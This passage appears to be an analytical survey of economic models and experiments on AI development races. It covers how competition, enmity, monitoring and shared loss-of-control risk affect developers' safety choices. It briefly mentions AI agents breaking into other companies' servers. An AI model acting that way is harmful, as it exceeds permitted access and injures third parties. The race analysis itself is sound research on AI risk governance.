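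If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%. Regulation helps when the risk is between them, because developers would be better off if all were careful but won't be careful without rules. Above 78%, the risk alone is enough to deter carelessness. Below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation does harm by delaying benefits that are worth the risk. In their simulations with a 60% risk, careless developers dominate short races and careful ones dominate long races, in which the final prize is too distant to be worth much.

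Regulating only where incentives fail is sound, but 33% is far too generous a limit for a technology that could kill people who aren't in the race. The limit comes from counting only the developers' potential losses, which can't exceed their winnings. Han and colleagues found that the limits stay the same when the competitors share the setback, but the calculation still leaves out harm to bystanders.

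### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the weaker side a chance. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. When luck plays a large part, cutting safety buys little, so states have less reason to do it. More decisive races are more dangerous under most conditions.

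Luck also changes the result about information. Ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races. In an example with high enmity, the switch comes at *m* = 6. Even in decisive races, secrecy may be only slightly safer. For the same example with no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster whether knowledge is public or private.

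Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the Americans hurried to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and didn't try to compete. The supposed missile gap led to a race because the Americans couldn't see how few missiles the Soviets had. These cases make the mechanism believable but don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations and nobody can measure *m* for any of them.

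The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect it too, since a laboratory can have an accident without winning. Each state then relies partly on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. In the example with a 50% chance of disaster, that chance rises to 75% if both sides' precautions count equally.

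### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states each gain knowledge at random over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy its best technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A hasty deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both sides. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk, so here too a winner that waits long enough gets a reliable tool. The main results also hold without the assumption that the highest level of knowledge removes all risk.

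A simplified case shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *q*. Losing costs it *e* and a disaster costs it 1. Gambling is better if

*e* > *q*/(*w* + *q*).

A state should take a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster if losing is more than a fifth as bad as a disaster. If the chance of winning is only 2%, losing has to be at least 83% as bad. So a state that is behind is dangerous if it hates losing and could still win by being reckless, but one with little chance of winning usually gives up.

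The leader may respond by deploying early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up instead, both sides may become more careful, because each now has a fair chance of winning with technology it understands. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner slightly too far behind to win honestly may cut a corner, while those who are level don't need to cheat and those far behind have given up. Experiments such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can test whether people behave this way.

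Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each deployment carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is behind, and they use only a weaker version if the other catches up. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the powerful technology that the higher risk had deterred them from using. A larger reduction would still make the race safer, as would a small one between bitter enemies who were going to deploy anyway.

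This is a reason to aim for large improvements in safety, but a poor reason to withhold small ones. This concern applies only if states know the risk and let it deter them. If they wrongly believe their AI is safe, they will deploy it with or without small improvements, so any improvement reduces the danger.

### Chips, subsidies and the number of companies

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, whereas teams in the 2013 model can't buy capability. The technology has three parameters: *α* is how fast safety improves with the computing power used for it, *β* is the same for performance, and *θ* is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its safety is multiplied by 2<sup>*α* − *θβ*</sup>.

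If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 0.5, doubling the inputs to both safety and performance improves safety by 19%. If *θ* is 1.5, the same doubling reduces safety by 16%, because the danger added by higher performance outweighs the extra safety work. Developers buy less computing power when it costs more, so higher prices make a race between equally matched developers safer if *θ* is more than *α*/*β* and more dangerous if it is less.

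Nobody knows the value of *θ* for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more harmless about as fast as they became more helpful, which would favour cheap computing. But that study concerned chatbots, and AI agents that can break into other companies' servers have caused their developers safety problems that chatbots could not. This suggests a higher *θ*, which favours expensive computing.

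A large enough subsidy for one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy may raise the chance of disaster, because the rivals are still competing. Even subsidising the more careful company can raise it when the rival is only slightly less careful and neglects safety to keep up.

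Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving many numerical examples and did not prove them for every case. The result about large subsidies also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If the favoured company wants more powerful AI for its own sake, or wants it sooner, it may use its advantage to go faster. That possibility is the weak point in Anthropic's hope that a wide American lead would make racing unnecessary.

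The number of companies matters differently in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies in the race. As the number of companies rises, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a certain number, the companies would expect building AGI to leave them worse off, but they race anyway. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they lose nothing by trying to win.

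That number also determines whether extra computing power makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Below it, giving each company more computing power reduces the risk, because the companies value their prize enough to protect it. Above it, giving them more increases the risk. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheap computing between equal competitors depends on the technology, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on how many companies are competing. A government would need to know both to tell whether a chip shortage makes AI safer.

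*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each company keeps its own computing power when another joins, which is more realistic for new entrants that bring their own data centres. Gan sets the model up so that three companies each put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable. With two companies, the share falls to 11%, and with four it rises to 95%, the most the model allows. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, each company may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

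More companies thus mean more danger in both models, despite their different assumptions. The models differ more on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's main example, when one of the three companies almost stops, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%. With a smaller prize, they might even speed up in response to a modest slowdown.

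### A clear leader or a close race

The models disagree most about whether it is safer for one side to be clearly ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that it is safer when capabilities are public, because a leader can give up some of its lead to take more precautions. Two teams that are exactly level have no lead to give up, so both cut safety to zero. Stafford and colleagues find that a clear lead is more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is capable.

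The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the laggard can do. In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Once the leader has set its safety level according to its lead, the laggard has no worthwhile way to win and can't do any harm, so its desperation doesn't matter. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can deploy an inferior technology today and win, or cause a disaster, before the leader is ready. A leader that waits to be safe gives the laggard more time to do so.

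| Model | Safer race | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | Clear leader, if capabilities are public | A laggard can't win without giving up more safety than winning is worth |
| **Emery-Xu and colleagues** | Clear leader, if capabilities are public, but a tie is less dangerous when luck matters | Cutting safety buys less when the outcome is uncertain |
| **Stafford and colleagues** | Close race if enmity is high and the laggard capable, otherwise clear leader | A laggard can deploy early and win from behind |
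| **Jensen and colleagues** | Leader with an overwhelming advantage, though a small advantage can be worse than none | Rivals who still have a chance cut corners to keep up |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a race between two companies in which a lead allows the leader to pause, but pausing helps its rival catch up. In one possible outcome, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. The company behind never pauses. If the two are level, both pause, unless they are already so far beyond what is safe that both keep racing.

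These models weren't built to forecast what the United States and China will do, but Stafford and colleagues' assumption fits a race to superintelligence better than the one from 2013. A developer several months behind could still let its AI improve itself unchecked while the leader ran tests. It might win that way, or it might lose control and harm everyone. An American lead of three to nine months could therefore be dangerous, because China couldn't ignore it but wouldn't be far enough behind to give up.

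A much longer lead might be safer, if the United States could get one without provoking the gamble in the process. Lowering enmity is a more reliable way to reduce the risk, because in both Armstrong and colleagues' model and Stafford and colleagues' model, it either reduces the chance of disaster or leaves it unchanged, regardless of who is ahead or by how much.

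## How the race changes if the winner may lose control

In the 2013 race model, a developer that gives up enough speed can be certain of controlling its AI. Nobody knows whether that is true of superintelligence. If even a careful winner might lose control, a state can't escape the danger by letting its rival win. Loss of control is then a shared hazard, meaning a risk of disaster that falls on everyone, whichever developer causes it.

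In some models, a shared danger leads states to stop racing out of pure self-interest, but in others they race as hard as if the danger didn't exist. The models differ mainly in how much safer the world becomes when one side holds back.

### A game with an unreliable prize

In an illustrative game with invented payoffs, the United States gets 1 if it wins the race and controls its AI, −1 if China does, and −4 if either country loses control. China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the winner keeps control with probability *q*.

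If China holds back, racing gives the United States 1 with probability *q* and −4 otherwise, an average of 5*q* − 4. Holding back gives it 0, so racing is better only if *q* is above 0.8, in which case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *q* is below 0.8, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does.

If China is already racing and the United States stays out, the United States gets −1 when China keeps control and −4 when China doesn't, an average of 3*q* − 4. If the United States joins, it is as likely to win as to lose, so the 1 and the −1 cancel out and the average is 4*q* − 4. Joining is better by *q* for any *q* above zero. When *q* is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30% either way, but joining averages −1.2 and staying out averages −1.9, because joining gives the United States a chance of winning.

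Doubt about control therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which both states may still race. It also reduces how much each state must trust the other before it stops racing. When *q* is 0.7, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above 58%. When *q* is 0.5, that threshold falls to 25%.

The race can end even if the two states don't trust each other, provided that racing makes the winner less likely to keep control of its AI. Suppose a state racing alone has a 70% chance of keeping control, but two states racing each other cut so many corners that the winner's chance falls below 52.5%. Joining the race then gives the United States a payoff below −1.9, so it does better by holding back, whether or not China races.

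| Chance of control, one state racing | Chance of control, both racing | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Payoff from holding back while the rival races | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 70% | −0.5 | −1.2 | −1.9 | Assurance game |
| 70% | 50% | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.9 | Both hold back |

The worse the disaster, the less a second racer has to reduce *q* before staying out is better. If the loss from losing control is *L* instead of 4, staying out is better once the second racer reduces *q* by more than 1/*L* of its value. With *L* at 100, a fall in *q* from 70% to just under 69.3% is enough. People who think loss of control could end civilisation therefore can't justify joining a race on the grounds that it is already dangerous unless they also believe that joining adds almost nothing to the danger.

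### States that only want to survive

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions of people who favour one. Katzke and Futerman grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then bring three dangers: a rival might attack to stop the project, the winner might lose control of its AI, or, if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might end democracy at home.

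Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat every army is the worst possible AI to lose control of, and that the sudden leap in capability it requires would leave little time to make it safe. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

One analysis concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In its illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will. Even very imperfect checks on an agreement could then be good enough. But the threshold is low because the payoff for mutual cooperation is set at 10, which is an assumption, like the other payoffs.

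In another, less hopeful example of theirs, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90% sure it can control it. It believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. The United States therefore builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and stopping carries a 20% risk. It would stop if a deal lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

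States' goals matter more here than Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. A state that only wants to survive gains nothing by winning against a rival that has held back. If winning is worth 0 instead of 1 in the small game, racing alone gives −4(1 − *q*), which is worse than restraint unless control is certain. Any doubt about control then produces an assurance game, whereas a state that values dominance for its own sake will race even if its rival holds back, until the doubt reaches 20%. People who call the race self-defence should therefore be eager for a deal they can verify. Amodei's call for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote, suggests that some people want more than survival.

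### Racing into a known danger

The most pessimistic result comes from the finance scholar David Tan. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

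- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment is worth its risks only if *V* is above [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", because both players rush to do something they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody did it.

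For example, if *π* is 0.7, *I* is 0.1 and *D* is 4, the suicide region runs from a prize of 0.14 to one of 1.86. Increasing *D* to 10 raises the upper end to 4.43 and leaves the lower end unchanged. A worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the prospect of a more destructive war makes a state more cautious because it can avoid retaliation by not striking first. Refraining from deploying AGI does not protect a state in this way if its rival deploys an equally dangerous AGI.

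The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that China will build advanced AI anyway, which is what the race argument is supposed to prove. The player that waits expects its rival to deploy immediately, with the same chance of disaster. Tan recognises the difference between this result and that of a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND. In their model, the players choose before the race starts, and cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. A state can accept both results, because it may be wise to agree not to start a race even if it would be foolish to leave one once a rival was about to finish.

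Tan's players would become cautious again if the difference between winning and losing were smaller. In the example with *D* at 4, the runner-up would need to receive about 48% of the prize before its rival waited as long as is best for both together. A penalty that only the winner pays would also work, but it would have to be twice what each player loses in the disaster to have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could put down such a deposit against global ruin.

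### How much of the danger a company counts

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives companies slightly more reason to slow down. In the paper, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company causes a third of the danger, so one that slows down reduces the total, but only by lowering its own third, and it falls behind both rivals.

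Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The 75% is an assumed input, not a measurement. Gan also sets the value of arriving early so that racing companies choose full speed, then uses the model to show what would happen if their incentives changed.

| Situation | Computing power used to make AI more capable | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
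|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies race for a prize and each counts a third of the danger from its own AI** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **They race for the prize but count all of that danger** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Speed wins no prize, but each counts a third of the danger** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **One rule sets the same pace for everyone, to maximise joint profit** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

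Racing carries 69 percentage points more risk than the common rule. Removing the prize for speed closes 63 points of that gap, or 91%, if it happens first, but only 39% if the companies have already started counting the whole danger. The average of the two is 65%, which falls to 44% if full speed has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%. Quoting the 91% alone as the share of the danger that competition causes would therefore be misleading.

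The model also shows that competition limits what companies' good intentions can achieve. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the companies would respond by going faster. If one company alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall only to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three companies.

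In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord can lower the risk but won't slow the race.

These companies count only what they would lose in a catastrophe. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would count much more, though Tan's result shows that this wouldn't help if the government's restraint didn't affect the risk.

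### When a state would stop for its own sake

In two other models, danger restrains the players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of disaster, and pausing, which carries none. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster brings a loss of *C*. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* measures how much winning matters. Racing makes a state more likely to win.

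Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper give these values:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, little luck** | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, more luck** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
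| **Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little luck** | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, the states race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From 1.6 to 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses out of self-interest, even if it doesn't trust the other. Someone who thinks losing control could mean extinction would presumably put *C* far above 8.9.

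If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races. When its lead is slightly larger than the advantage that racing brings, and *C* is 2 or 3, the leader prefers to be safe and still wins 62% of the time. The laggard sees a real chance of overtaking the leader, so it takes the risk of racing, much as the desperate laggard does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

The result at high values of *C* depends on the model treating a pause as slow, safe development. A state that pauses against an equal rival still wins 18% of the time, and its AI is then perfectly safe. This lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%, which is why pausing can be worthwhile against a rival that races. Under a true moratorium, a state that stopped alone would never win, so it wouldn't reduce the risk and would always do better to race. Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium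 on superintelligence, but it is a better case for careful development.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states' estimates of *C* are rising, citing experts' warnings, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This is reasonable evidence about the United States and its allies. It is weaker evidence about the Chinese leadership, and the game requires both sides to be worried.

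States and companies also watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full development speed, and disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of it. A company's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at rate *β* as its rival's does. Let *λ* be the average danger of racing, as a yearly rate. If the companies start level, with AI only just within what safety research can handle:

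- when *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they can't sustain a safe pace;
- when *λ* is between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria;
- when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium but keeping to a safe pace is.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of full speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the companies give up less by waiting for it.

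The prisoner's dilemma disappears in this model. Below the lower limit, the companies race because both earn more that way, even after allowing for the risk. Above it, they can always sustain the safe pace if each expects the other to. A company that speeds up gains no head start, because its rival sees it immediately and can speed up too. But this model, like Han and colleagues', leaves out harm to bystanders.

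### What one side's restraint achieves

| Model | Does danger make self-interested players hold back? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Yes, if each thinks the other may do so too | Trust |
| Tan | No, once a rival is about to deploy | How much the loser gets |
| Gan | Only a little | The prize for speed and the share of the danger each company counts |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if losing control is bad enough | The cost of disaster compared with the value of winning |
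| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, if the danger is high enough | The danger compared with the profit from racing, and how soon rivals notice each other |

Economists' models of the race give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a player can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back doesn't reduce the danger, so the danger doesn't affect the player's decision. In Gan's model, a player that holds back can reduce its own third of the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it may win safely and prevent the disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leader's AI creates danger, so the leader can stop the danger from growing for as long as it stays ahead, and its rival may slow down in response.

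Tan's assumption is too pessimistic for the United States and China while the United States leads. An American slowdown would probably delay Chinese developers too, and when one side rushes, the other has a reason to skip tests. The assumption becomes more realistic near the end of a race, when both sides have nearly everything they need, so restraint does more good early in the race than late.

### Rivals who hide their progress

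At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. If the two men meant what they said, their companies are in an assurance game, and the difficulty is checking whether rivals have stopped.

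AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know right away how fast they are progressing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival finds out, where *g* is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed. If the safe pace is half speed and the secret lasts six months, the company gains three months of full-speed progress. If the danger is above the upper limit, companies can keep to the safe pace however long the delay is. Otherwise, they can do so only if the delay is short. Between the two limits, a long delay brings back the prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would gain from going slower but neither can rely on the other to do it.

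Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can stop for good. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the danger outweighs the profit from going further. If each takes long enough to find out, racing forever, which ends in certain disaster, is also an equilibrium, because a company that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival noticed and followed.

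Improving monitoring can also make matters worse at first. When a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both companies wait, neither stops. If monitoring becomes faster still, waiting gains them too little to be worth the risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race was safer when players didn't know who was ahead. Here, the race is more dangerous when players can't see whether their rivals have slowed down. That could be hard for states to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong.

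The time two countries have to catch a cheat also shrinks. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a follower six months behind a leader that has paused. The follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to learn from them as it gets closer. This supports tilmanr and Schaeffer's argument that a seven-month lead would last longer than seven months if American companies stopped.

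But both countries keep adding computing power during a pause. After two years, a follower that cheated could catch up in less than six months. The other side would need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the burden of that monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the pause. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. That figure depends on hypothetical payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause that both sides want in its first year may break down in its second, even if neither has changed its mind about the danger.

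### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far, both players have agreed on how likely the winner is to keep control. Suppose instead that, in the small game, the United States thinks the chance is 70% and China thinks it is 90%. China then expects to gain by racing whatever the United States does. The United States would hold back if China did, but because China races, it races too. One player's confidence is therefore enough to start a race, and the more worried player makes it worse by joining.

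The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will race because it overestimates its chance of keeping control. Suppose the true chance is too low to justify racing, but each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly believing it is high enough. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person or group determines whether the action is taken.

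A leader may also think that only its own AI would be safe. Tan calls the extra reason to race that this creates the "saviour premium":

*D*(*π*<sub>own</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>).

If a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, and *D* is 4, the premium is 1.6. That exceeds the deployment cost in the earlier example, so the state would rush to deploy an otherwise worthless AI to stop its rival from deploying first. If *D* is 10, the premium is 4. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors.

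Amodei's belief that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones has this form. He may be right about the Chinese projects, but Chinese developers could think the same about American ones, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be their best evidence. Suppose each side puts its own chance of control at 90% and the other's at 50%, when both are really 70%. Each expects to gain 0.5 by racing alone, so both race, and each ends up with −1.2 on average instead of the 0 it could have had. Because both are overconfident, an assurance game looks to each of them like a prisoner's dilemma.

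The premium depends on the difference between the two sides, so making the rival's AI safer weakens the case for racing against it. An American company that shared its safety methods with Chinese developers would have less reason to hurry.

Tan doubts that a serious but survivable accident would slow the race. If both sides learned only that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, the larger *D* would still cancel out, and a state that trusted its own AI more than its rival's would even speed up. Tan is too pessimistic about domestic accidents, because an accident at an American company should also make Americans less sure of their own AI, which would shrink the premium. Much would depend on whose AI caused the accident, and on whether the other side took it as a warning or as proof that foreigners are careless.

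Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if each company suspects that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is weak, two sensible companies will almost certainly stop. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If it is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both companies are sensible and would have preferred to stop. If the same holds for states, an American government convinced that China would never stop would race even if China were willing to stop.

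## Experiments on competition and risk-taking

Models of AI races predict what players would do by assuming that they consistently pursue their own interests. Experiments show how people behave under similar incentives, though only for small sums and under simple rules.

### An AI race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a laboratory test of the race models. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The players then saw each other's choice. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after every later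 round.

Two Safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, or 50 each in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of this was

maximum risk × (Unsafe moves / rounds played),

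where the maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Losers couldn't suffer a setback.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Mutual restraint was therefore much better for both players at the two higher levels, but it was fragile, because one Unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carried a 10% risk of a setback and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

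### What predicted unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. But people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The experimenters measured attitudes to risk by having each person pick one of six gambles, and found that these attitudes made no detectable difference to people's choices.

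The experimenters added the group with a 10% maximum after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for players' backgrounds and leave out the first round. The groups also played on different dates, and 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. So it isn't clear that the lower risk caused the extra Unsafe play.

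Among 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their opponents. In one regression, the odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe as after the opponent had played Safe. Someone with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, and just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). That analysis accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent copying may be a difference between pairs.

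The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. In one version of the regression, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but only when both players had just played Safe. The result was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play by those ahead.

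Even if people did take more risks when behind, they may have done so for the points rather than out of fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could earn more points by choosing Unsafe without expecting a setback.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment can't show that competition causes people to take risks, because everyone in it had one rival and competed for the same prize. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, and people might have chosen them just as often if they had raced against the clock instead of a rival. To find out, the experimenters would have needed a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. They acknowledge this, but they also suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, which may be good advice but isn't something they tested.

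Participants also bore their own risks alone, whereas the hazard in Gan's model is shared. People might take more risks when others share the harm, or fewer because they don't want to hurt anyone.

The players were also anonymous strangers, not governments. They had two minutes for each decision and could not talk, make agreements or ask for advice. Governments can do all of these things, but they also answer to people who profit from the race, so it is hard to say whether they would be more careful than the players.

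### Contests and patent races

Some older experiments did vary the amount of competition. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) had people compete in groups of two or eight. In some contests a better performance only improved the odds of winning, while in others the best performance won outright. People could take more risk for a chance of performing better, but this also made failure more likely. They were especially prone to take more risk in groups of eight where the best performance won outright. This fits the theoretical models in which extra rivals and decisive leads make a race more dangerous.

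Competition can increase risk-taking, but it doesn't always do so, and the rules of the contest matter a great deal. In *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Filippin and Gioia (2017) varied how competitive a task was while keeping the financial incentives equivalent, then measured how people handled risk afterwards. If anything, competition made people more cautious, especially the men, but the effect was not statistically significant. In *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) found that people seemed to enjoy taking risks for its own sake, and that the incentives of a contest might take away some of that enjoyment.

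Patent-race experiments show how people behave when they are ahead or behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of players chose no, low or high research effort each round, with effort costing money, until one reached a target. Players who were level invested most, leaders invested less and followers invested least. But in an earlier experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind.

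Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues, in which stronger competition raised investment by players who were level and reduced it among those who were behind. So laggards in patent races often give up, while the AI experiment offers some weak evidence that they become reckless. The cost of trying to catch up could explain the difference. Laggards in the patent races had to pay for extra effort and would probably lose anyway, whereas Unsafe moves in the AI race cost a loser nothing. A real AI company that falls behind faces both incentives, since buying more chips is expensive but skipping safety tests saves money.

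Another experiment they review, by Silipo in 2005, let players cooperate on research. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish. If states behave the same way, an agreement between equals would be easiest to reach early in the race and most likely to fail near the end, when AI would be most dangerous.

### Language models in the same game

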